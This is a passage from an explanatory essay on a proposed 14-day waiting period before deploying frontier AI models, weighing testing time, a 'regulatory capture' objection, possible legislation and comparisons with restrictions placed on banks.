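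A short wait could still be useful for testing. One GPT-4 tester needed two months to find some dangerous abilities, so a 60-day wait would have been just about long enough, and a 14-day wait too short.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, raised the opposite objection, Axios reported in December. He called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," meaning that a leading company was shaping the rules to suit itself. The objection has some basis, because audits and evaluators cost a small company a larger share of its revenue than they cost Anthropic. But the wait would most restrain the companies with the strongest models and give their rivals time to catch up. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and courts to keep holding AI companies liable for harm. A company trying to capture its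 regulator would normally want protection from such laws and liability.

Congress may soon consider such a law. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and their leaders have called for an AI bill, though the White House may resist it. For now, Anthropic alone decides when its 14-day wait begins, because the wait applies only to models that it judges to have advanced the frontier. Monzo and Starling had trouble applying restrictions that depended on a similar judgement about which customers were high-risk.

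The caps on N26 and Wells Fargo rewarded quick repairs, but the proposed wait would end on a fixed day whether or not the safety team had finished its work. If the wait instead lasted until an outside evaluator accepted the company's safety case, engineers who wanted to use the new model would have a reason to help the safety team finish.
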